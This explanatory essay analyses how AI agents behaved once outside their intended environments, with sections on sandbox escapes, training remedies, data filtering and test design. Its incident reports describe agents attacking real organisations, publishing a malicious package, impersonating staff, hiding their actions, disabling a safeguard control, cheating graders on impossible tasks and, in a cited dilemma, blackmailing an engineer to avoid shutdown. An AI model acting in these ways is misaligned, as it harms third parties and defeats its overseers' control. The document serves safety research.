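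Such a rule works only for changes that somebody recognises. Before its first serious accident, the Therac-25 in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients over two years, which would have looked like a successful trial. But the error appeared only when an operator edited the treatment data very quickly, and the operator had become faster with practice. Her speed changed the machine's setting, although nobody had moved or altered the machine.

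## How AI agents have behaved once outside their intended environment

The examples so far have used an invented number for P(harm | E fails), the chance that a system does harm once it is outside its intended environment. The incidents of 2026 and several later tests provide some evidence about the real value.

### Three Claude models that reached real companies

Three of the Claude models that broke into real organisations from Irregular's exercises behaved quite differently once outside them. Anthropic had wrongly told all three that they had no internet access and hadn't told them which systems were off limits. The models lacked the safeguards used in Anthropic's products but had their normal safety training.

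Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. After about 1,800 failed actions against a fictional company, it found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded users' records and deleted an account. For its September 2026 alignment assessment, Anthropic paused copies of the transcript at various points and questioned the model. The model said the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. When asked who had given permission, it always admitted that it had none. Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue, and found that forbidding access affected its behaviour more than proving the company was real. The model acted against the company in 69% of unedited re-runs, 67% with added proof that the company was real, 23% with a notice forbidding access, and none with a prohibition from the operator.

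Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, after dismissing evidence that it was on the real internet. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that the internet it could see was simulated. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions came with reasoning that clearly reached the same conclusion.

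Stronger evidence that the target was real did little to stop Mythos 5. When signs of a real system were added at the point where it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the original route only when the transcript stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of re-runs.

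The third model, an internal research prototype, lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Later it recognised a real company's name and stopped. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of it stopping within 100 actions would be about 43%. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

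In July Anthropic considered these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. By September it described biased reasoning and recklessness, and regretted having inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. The later view seems right for Mythos 5, because if a mistaken belief fully explained its conduct, that conduct should have changed with the evidence. But the re-runs probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, since each began with a transcript in which the model was already well on its way out of bounds.

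### The same model with people to deceive

Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide its actions in these incidents. Mythos 5 did worse in late July, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a hacking exercise. AISI had deliberately allowed live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

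Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are shaky because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

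AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it did not think models with alignment training needed to be told. It is still unsure to what extent the agent thought the situation was fictional. Even so, a model that had hidden nothing in Anthropic's incidents hid evidence of what it had done in AISI's case, so a few incidents are a poor guide to the worst that a model will do.

### Whether newer models behave better

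In its July report, Anthropic noted that only the newest of its three models had stopped on its own. It said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. The warning was sensible, because even if age had no effect on behavior, the newest of three models would be the best behaved a third of the time. The models also had different tasks and saw different evidence, and the 5.5% result suggests that the newest one stopped partly by luck.

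Anthropic has since compared eight models in two kinds of simulation. In one, the model gets a hacking exercise that it can solve only by going outside the stated limits. In the other, it gets ordinary programming and data work that it can finish only by crossing the sandbox boundary. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary work |
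|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Newer models try to leave the sandbox less often, except for Mythos 5. On severe harm in the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic doubts that the tests rank the models precisely, because an AI auditor runs each scenario and tries to draw out bad behaviour.

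On a different test, a newer OpenAI model behaved worse than an older one. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports an AISI study that took place entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The targets were out of scope, and nobody had asked for the attacks. Because these figures count completed attacks, some of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness, though the distinction makes little difference to potential targets.

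### When the task has no solution

In nearly all of these cases, the agent was stuck. The research prototype's target had disappeared, and Opus 4.7 had made no progress against its own target. In a fourth incident at Anthropic, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command did not work. It tried to end the exercise seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into another organisation's machine, which it treated as part of the exercise.

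The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unsanctioned message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason.

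Tasks that have never been solved may still be possible, and nobody knows exactly how many are impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate 30% to 40%, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's interview with the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's count, because if 30% of the tasks were impossible, models would have produced correct answers to about 70 impossible tasks. Either the estimate is too high or some of those answers came from cheating.

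Redwood Research, which independently reviewed the incident, reports that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to notes Ben Arent took at a talk by two OpenAI staff, agents reasoned that the task was impossible and knew the route was out of scope, but concluded that they should continue because their peers were using it.

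An agent can behave like this on an ordinary office task, not just a hacking task. In May 2026, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete. The spreadsheet referred to online documents that the agent could not open because it had no internet access. The agent tried to break through an internal service to reach them, but failed.

However, agents can misbehave even when their task is possible. Faulty instructions at AISI led some agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the exercise without going out of scope, but others misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. An impossible task is also much less dangerous if the agent can give up. When Anthropic re-ran the research prototype with a working command for ending a broken task, and promised no penalty for using it, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

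### Agents told never to give up

In October 2026 the AI safety company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave AI agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the company asked for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The instructions did not tell the agents to break into anything or impersonate anyone. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the safeguards in Google's customer interface switched on. Epoch has not independently confirmed the model.

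On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's real website for administrators' credentials and private test records. Epoch noticed and opened a hotline where the agents could write to its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 487 messages, some in the names of real Epoch employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up. Trajectory Labs found out from the transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

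The two organisations moved the tests to a copy of the site. On 23 October some agents worked out that it was a copy and went back to the real one, and when Trajectory Labs blocked their route, an agent found another. AndreyEx separates this phase from the tests after 26 October, in which Epoch took part knowing that agents could reach its site. Finally, Trajectory Labs put agents in sealed environments with no network. In all three completed runs, they disabled a dummy control that appeared to be blocking the connection. This did not get them out, because there was no connection, but it shows they were willing to remove a safeguard.

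According to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*, Trajectory Labs suspended the tests on 2 November. It has admitted it should have obtained Epoch's permission first, and now recommends fully isolated environments even for tests unrelated to hacking (Tom's Hardware France's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*).

The instruction was extreme, but customers do write similar ones, and a person who received it would not normally start impersonating strangers. To learn how much of the behaviour the instruction caused, researchers would have to give agents the same impossible task without it. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that 80 agents in total worked on ten invented problems. The agents shared techniques, so there were far fewer than 80 independent trials.

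### Whether it helps to know that the target is real

Mistaken beliefs about the setting explain less of this behavior than they first seemed to. They were prominent in the cases at Anthropic, and correcting them sometimes worked. The research prototype stopped in every re-run when researchers inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real. But Opus 4.7 knew its target was real, and OpenAI's agents knew they were out of scope. The agents at Trajectory Labs moved from a harmless copy of a site to the real one, presumably because the copy was unlikely to hold the answers.

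An agent looking for real data has a reason to prefer a real target. Recognising that a system is real therefore restrains the agent only if it also avoids systems it isn't authorised to use. This makes it risky to rely on cues such as warnings that a system is live, and better to tell agents plainly which systems they may access.

### What changes when someone states the limits

Anthropic tested whether its AI agents would escape their sandboxes in a study called Siren, published on 24 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, each with an easily found flaw. The agent gets a routine system-administration job, which it sometimes cannot finish from inside the sandbox. Something that would help, such as a password or an imitation of an internet service, is available outside. The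 instructions may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but they never permit the agent to leave. A second, sealed sandbox surrounds the first.

Siren distinguishes looking or reaching outside from misaligned use, meaning using what is there in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Without the safeguards that come with Anthropic's products, four recent models (Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but engaged in misaligned use in 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7% and Mythos 5 in 25.8%. Mythos 5.1 had made no attempt to leave the sandbox in Anthropic's September simulation, which is a reason not to read too much into any single test.

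Anthropic then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the agents' standing instructions. The rules, for example, forbid using credentials unrelated to the task and require the agent to stop and report if it lacks something it needs. Escape attempts fell by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. For the recent models, they fell to about 2% or less, according to the company's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). But Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Mythos 5 still escaped in nearly a quarter of scenarios. If the rules cut its rate by at least 68%, it must have escaped in roughly three quarters or more of them before.

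OpenAI reports an even larger effect. After the Hugging Face incident, it measured how often a model compromised out-of-scope infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate was about a hundred times lower when the model ran with production instructions than with the short, generic ones OpenAI uses for research models. The model also ran in a production harness, the software that connects it to its tools, so the instructions may not account for the whole drop. OpenAI's report names ChatGPT as the source of the instructions in one place and its coding agent, Codex, in another.

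Instructions may not reliably restrain an agent. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its limits immediately before its next action, the model stopped 90% of the time, but it stopped only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. Each incident involved well over a thousand actions, so an instruction given at the start might have lost its effect long before the agent reached a real system. The agent that Li and colleagues tested also often acknowledged a restriction and then ignored it.

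In Siren, a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox also reduced escape attempts by 7 to 33 percentage points. IT之家's *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* reports that when Anthropic combined the instructions and reporting tools with "auto mode", which checks each command before it runs, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic still says that none of this replaces a properly configured sandbox. Its agent documentation states that a model's behaviour is not a security control, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

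### How far these tests predict ordinary use

Nearly all of these results come from models running without some of the protection that customers get.

| Case | Safeguards off | Could the agent finish the task as set? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's incidents | Cyber classifiers and product monitoring | Not once its target was unreachable, in two of the four |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Cyber classifiers, product instructions and auto-review | No model ever had for 22% of tasks |
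| AISI, live internet | Cyber classifiers | Yes, though some agents had reason to think not |
| AISI, simulated test of Astra | Cyber classifiers | Not reported |
| Siren | Product safeguards | Not always |
| Trajectory Labs | None in Google's interface | Never |

Anthropic found that the missing safeguards would have helped. Its cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research prototype's, perhaps because its attack closely resembled the exercise. The high rates in hacking tests therefore overstate what a customer is likely to see. But cyber classifiers are designed to catch hacking, and they give less protection when an agent misuses an ordinary password during routine maintenance, as in Siren. The safeguards in Google's interface also did not stop the agents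 at Trajectory Labs from attacking a real site.

These tests also deliberately create the conditions for misconduct. They estimate how often an agent misbehaves when its task is blocked and there is a way out, but Anthropic says it does not know how often such conditions arise in real use. Suppose customers give an agent 10 million tasks, and in one of every 1,000 the task is blocked and the boundary has a gap. A model that misuses the gap 1% of the time would cause 100 incidents, and one that does so 25.8% of the time would cause 2,580. If the conditions arise in one task in a million, the totals are 0.1 and about 2.6. Siren helps with the choice between the two models, but it cannot show how many incidents to expect in real use.

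Models also often suspect that they are in a test. Clubic reports that the four recent models raised the possibility in 43% to 67% of Siren scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. If suspicion makes a model more careful, the recent models' low rates make them look somewhat safer than they are. But suspicion could also make a model less careful. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, every model that did severe harm had correctly reasoned that the situation was fake in some way. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) reports that Oscar O'Rahilly, one of Siren's developers, says other experiments suggest Claude may keep to its limits better when it takes a situation to be real. In that case, the tests would make the models look worse than they are.

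Until someone settles this, comparisons within a test deserve more trust than the rates themselves. Suspicion probably affects a model about equally with and without a written rule, so the finding that rules reduce escapes is fairly secure, unlike a claim that an agent will misbehave in 1% of a company's own tasks.

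## Whether safe behaviour can be made to survive loss of containment

In June 1974 a pipe failed at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, that was circulating many tonnes of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people. A stronger pipe would have made the leak less likely, but the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz thought designers should first ask whether they needed so much of the liquid. "What you don't have, can't leak," he wrote. He urged them to keep less of a dangerous material on site, replace it with a safer one, or use it at lower temperatures and pressures, an approach engineers call inherent safety. An empty tank stays harmless without maintenance, unlike a full tank with a wall around it.

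An AI model that never learned how to make a dangerous virus fits Kletz's principle well. A model that learned how but also learned to refuse fits it less well, because the hazard is still there and the refusal can fail. But both properties go wherever the model goes, unlike a filter on the developer's servers.

### What stays behind

How much protection a system loses depends on how it leaves its intended environment.

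| Safeguard | An agent gets out of its sandbox | Somebody copies the model |
|---|---|---|
| Network limits and permissions | Partly or wholly lost | Lost |
| Filters and monitors on the developer's servers | Still work, if they are on | Lost |
| The operator's written instructions | Still there, but may lose their effect | Lost |
| Trained behaviour | Remains | Remains until somebody retrains the model |
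| Missing knowledge | Remains, but the agent may look it up | Remains, and is harder to restore |

In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, agents' commands reached outside systems, but the models kept running where their developers could have filtered the output. Anthropic's classifiers would therefore have worked even after the sandbox failed, but they would not protect against misuse of a stolen copy. OpenAI measured a hundredfold drop in attacks when using production instructions and the production harness, and anyone who runs the model without them likewise loses that benefit.

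### Training an agent to stop

Developers can train an agent to respect its scope by giving it practice tasks that list what it may use, leaving open a tempting route that isn't on the list, and rewarding only work that keeps to the list. They need to vary the limits widely, because an agent that has practised only with forbidden websites may not learn to avoid using a forbidden password.

It is harder to train an agent to stop when it cannot finish a task legitimately. Suppose a solution scores 1 point in training and anything else scores 0. On an impossible task, the agent gets nothing for stopping but gets a point for cheating if the grader misses it. If the grader misses half of all cheating, cheating scores 0.5 on average. The developer could reward stopping with 0.6 points, but then the agent would also score more on average by stopping on any solvable task where its chance of success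 was below 60%. Penalising cheating avoids this problem. If the agent loses 3 points when the grader catches it, cheating scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3, or −1, on average, so stopping is better even if it scores 0.

Both remedies have side effects. A penalty gives the agent a reason to hide its cheating. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to fool an automatic grader. None of the attempts it saw to falsify the record of their actions affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. A reward for stopping can teach an agent to quit too easily. When Anthropic examined the training of Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, 18.6% of the episodes it flagged involved an invented excuse for giving up. Developers can reduce this problem by deliberately making some tasks impossible, so that they know when stopping is the right answer.

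### When an agent cannot tell whether its setting is real

An agent that is unsure whether it is in a simulation can mistake a simulation for the real world or the real world for a simulation, and the second mistake is usually much worse. Suppose an agent in a hacking exercise is considering attacking a machine that its instructions do not mention. Stopping would waste a test run worth $1,000, while attacking would do $1 million of damage if the machine belongs to a stranger.

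| The agent's choice | Cost if the setting is real | Cost if it is a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treat it as real and stop | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Treat it as a simulation and go ahead | $1 million | Nothing |

Going ahead is worthwhile only if there is less than a one in 1,000 chance that the setting is real. An agent that is 99% sure it is in a simulation should therefore still stop, and if the setting turns out to be real, its mistaken belief does no harm.

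But the agent should not make this calculation itself, because biased reasoning can produce any probability that justifies continuing. When Mythos 5 found signs that it was on the real internet, it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, and carried on. A fixed rule to treat every uncertain setting as real leaves less room for biased reasoning. The rule also has to cover the people the agent deals with. In Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of the runs in which it did severe harm. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people for bots or actors.

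Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in those simulations only after stating that their environment was fake, so a model that perfectly followed the rule about uncertain settings might have done none. But if the stated belief was only an excuse, taking it away could lead the model to find another. The rule would not have stopped Opus 4.7, which knew that its target was real and assumed that it had permission, but a rule to act only with explicit permission might have.

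The rule's main drawback is that it can spoil tests of dangerous abilities. If a model refuses to attack anything that looks real, a realistic hacking test will understate its ability. Testers can get around this by naming the machines it may attack, so that it has permission whether or not they are real. This works less well when the test is meant to measure whether the model can find its own targets. Ordinary users would also notice the rule when an agent asked for confirmation before deleting what was only a test database.

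Tests of the model's behaviour, however, would become more informative, because a model that treats a test as real behaves as it would outside the test.

### What training has achieved so far

Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment, its term for harmful acts that an AI agent chooses in pursuit of its own aims. Researchers put models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail him. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's announcement of the work, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on that test.

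A model may get a perfect score only because it has learned the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of improving Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of runs across three such dilemmas. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained why the AI declined, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of these examples it fell to about 1%.

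Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples that looked very different from the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on these examples worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a wider assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. When they left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate went back up to 19%.

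A system that has left its intended environment is likely to meet situations that its training didn't cover. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 resembles the CoinRun agent, which had learned to run to the right instead of to the coin.

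Kutasov and colleagues blame the original problem mostly on a gap in training. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety examples were chats in which the model had no tools. Adding tool descriptions to those examples substantially reduced misbehaviour, even though the model did not need the tools to answer. They also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one dilemma when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Renaming a model may therefore remove some of its trained restraint, though newer training may have reduced this effect.

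Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing the principles they were meant to follow before training them on examples of good conduct. The documents substantially reduced agentic misalignment. Two models trained on identical examples could also end up with different values if their earlier documents differed.

AI systems can do some of this research themselves. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score, depending on the failure. They also worked on tests Claude had not seen while developing them, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

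On deception, Claude's methods covered 85% of the distance on average, compared with 20% for those of six experienced researchers. This comparison overstates Claude's advantage, because Claude could test and revise its ideas, with more than 150 attempts in one run, whereas the researchers had up to eight hours and could not test theirs. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

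In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Within 60 hours it found a method that covered 65% of the distance, close to the 72% covered by the released model. However, a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts, so developers who use this approach have to check the model doing the research as well as its results. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues' improvements did last through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging, but their methods were different.

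Since the incidents, Anthropic has also replayed the moments just before its models did harm, to see what different models would do next. When it replayed the run in which Mythos 5 published malicious software, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% and Opus 5 every time. In the research prototype's run, Mythos 5.1 held back about 75% of the time, but Opus 5 almost never did. A model's restraint in one situation therefore did not reliably predict its restraint in another, though both involved hacking exercises that had gone wrong.

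Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate from training. The company could not find a single cause for the especially severe bias in Mythos 5, so it cannot be sure it has removed the cause.

### When training rewards the wrong habit

Reinforcement learning makes whatever behaviour earned a reward more likely to happen again, whether or not the developers wanted that behaviour. If an agent cannot solve a task legitimately, it can earn a reward only by cheating. Even a small share of such tasks can therefore teach the agent a habit of cheating that the rest of its training never requires.

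OpenAI found this in the training of the models behind the Hugging Face breach. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to produce a social media post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, gained full control of its machine and changed the time, and OpenAI's system rewarded this too.

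Agents probed their surroundings in this way more and more often during one training run, particularly when their usual tools were missing or broken. They sent each other unauthorised messages about as often as before, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data an agent was not supposed to share, became much more common. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended. What counts as cheating can also be unclear, since developers often want an agent to find a shortcut.

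This pattern doesn't prove that the rewards caused the breach, because many other things change during training. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection more directly by training a large Claude model on 80 real training environments known to allow cheating. The trained model attacked outside companies in simulations based on the 2026 incidents, even after describing the targets as real. The original model never made an unauthorised attack in the same simulations. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face case, Anthropic reports that the cheating model attacked in 38% of runs and that eight of its production models never did.

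The experiment used far more exploitable tasks than a careful developer knowingly would, so it shows that rewarded cheating can produce this behaviour, but not how much of it a typical training run would produce. Anthropic suspects that faulty environments contributed to its own incidents. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had also learned to add excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty.

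Safety training may hide a model's misalignment without removing it. thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes the abstract of an Anthropic study in which a model that had learned to cheat became willing to sabotage code. After standard safety training in chat, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved as an agent. More varied safety training and preventing the cheating both worked better.

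A less intuitive remedy is to ask for cheating explicitly during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added an instruction such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to training prompts where the example answers did that. Models trained this way picked up less of the cheating habit and kept nearly all of the useful skills. Presumably they learned to treat cheating as something to do on request. That would help in ordinary use but offer less protection against an operator who asks the model to cheat.

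### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Anyone with a copy of a model can usually train away its refusals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes the view that safety training often puts a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Developers can follow Kletz's advice more closely by removing dangerous material from a model's training text.

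O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter with two stages:

1. A simple program looks for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". It keeps every document that contains fewer than two of them, which is about 92% of the text.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, reads the remaining documents and removes those that seem dangerous.

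Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed everything the list had caught, including many harmless documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions about weapons-related biology, but the researchers saw no decline in the models' other abilities.

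To test how well filtering would hold up once other people had the models, the researchers retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred. Retraining on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either. By contrast, circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working after retraining on Wikipedia articles. A hospital that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own records could destroy the safeguard without intending to.

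The resistance is modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material would be a bigger obstacle, because the fairly harmless dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to create, though a well-funded group could pay for something similar.

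A person can also supply the missing information directly. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. Combining filtering with circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

This weakness matters especially for agents, because an agent that gets onto the internet can look up what its developer left out. Losing containment then partly undoes the safeguard that was supposed to survive it. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model. That is a good answer to the worry that people will seek the model's help, but it is less reassuring about an agent acting on its own.

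Later work suggests that filtering can be more precise. A mostly harmless article may contain a few dangerous sentences, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models did little better than guessing.

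The effect grew with model size, which is promising, but the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Rathi and Radford also addressed the worry that a model has to understand a dangerous topic to refuse questions about it. In their tests, models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

*DETER* (2026) examines whether developers can make a model harder to retrain on a forbidden subject by using the material that a filter removes. Anthropic has studied ways to confine dangerous knowledge to particular parameters, so that a developer can remove it after training. A company could then keep a full version for vetted scientists and publish one without the dangerous knowledge.

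Filtering seems to work for knowledge and much less well for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on any particular facts. No such filter would have removed the recklessness in the 2026 incidents. Removing hacking skills would also be difficult without making the model a worse programmer, since much of what helps someone find a security flaw also helps them fix it. Filtering therefore supports an argument from inability better for biological weapons than for hacking agents.

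### Why a clean test record proves little

Even if a developer has made a model safe outside containment, the developer still needs a way to check that it is. Anthropic admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in the incidents. It had never tested the models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. It has since added such a test but expects other gaps to remain.

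More of the usual tests might not have helped. The model that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained to cheat was willing to attack strangers' computers, yet ordinary alignment tests hardly detected the problem. It behaved well wherever there was no clear score to earn. A model that misbehaves only under particular conditions is much harder to catch than the kind of saboteur described in Anthropic's January 2026 study, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*.

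A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put twelve models in a fictional AI laboratory, each in the role of an agent that had objected to an experiment and could secretly sabotage it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. It wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20, more often than any other model. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that suspicion had any effect. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

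*anthropic has some alignment problems*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that current reinforcement learning probably pushes models towards recognising tests, because this helps them earn rewards quickly even where they cannot cheat. If that is right, the tendency will grow with more training unless developers counteract it. They can make tests more realistic, but a more capable model may get better at telling tests from real use.

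Rare failures would be hard to rule out even if no model ever recognised a test. If a model fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A developer therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to show the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3 million to show it is below one in a million.

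The study by Lynch and colleagues is a good example. Ten of their twelve models never secretly sabotaged the experiment in a total of 200 runs. By the 3/n rule, the average rate for the ten is below about 1.5%. But each model had only 20 runs, so any one of them could still have a rate of about 14%. (The rule gives 15%, because it is slightly too high when n is small.)

The bound is weaker still if the model can recognise tests. If a model passes 1,000 tests but recognised 600 of them and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 400 are informative, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 0.75%. If it recognised all 1,000, its clean record is no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

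The bound also applies only to situations like those in the tests. For example, Mythos 5.1's clean record in Anthropic's September sandbox simulation did not carry over to Siren.

Developers need far fewer trials if they stage the dangerous condition. Suppose a blocked task and an open boundary coincide once in 10,000 uses. If a model passes 3,000 independent trials in that condition, its failure rate there is below about 0.1%, so such failures should occur in fewer than one in 10 million uses overall. Showing this with randomly chosen tasks would take about 30 million trials. But developers have to think of the condition beforehand and know how often it arises.

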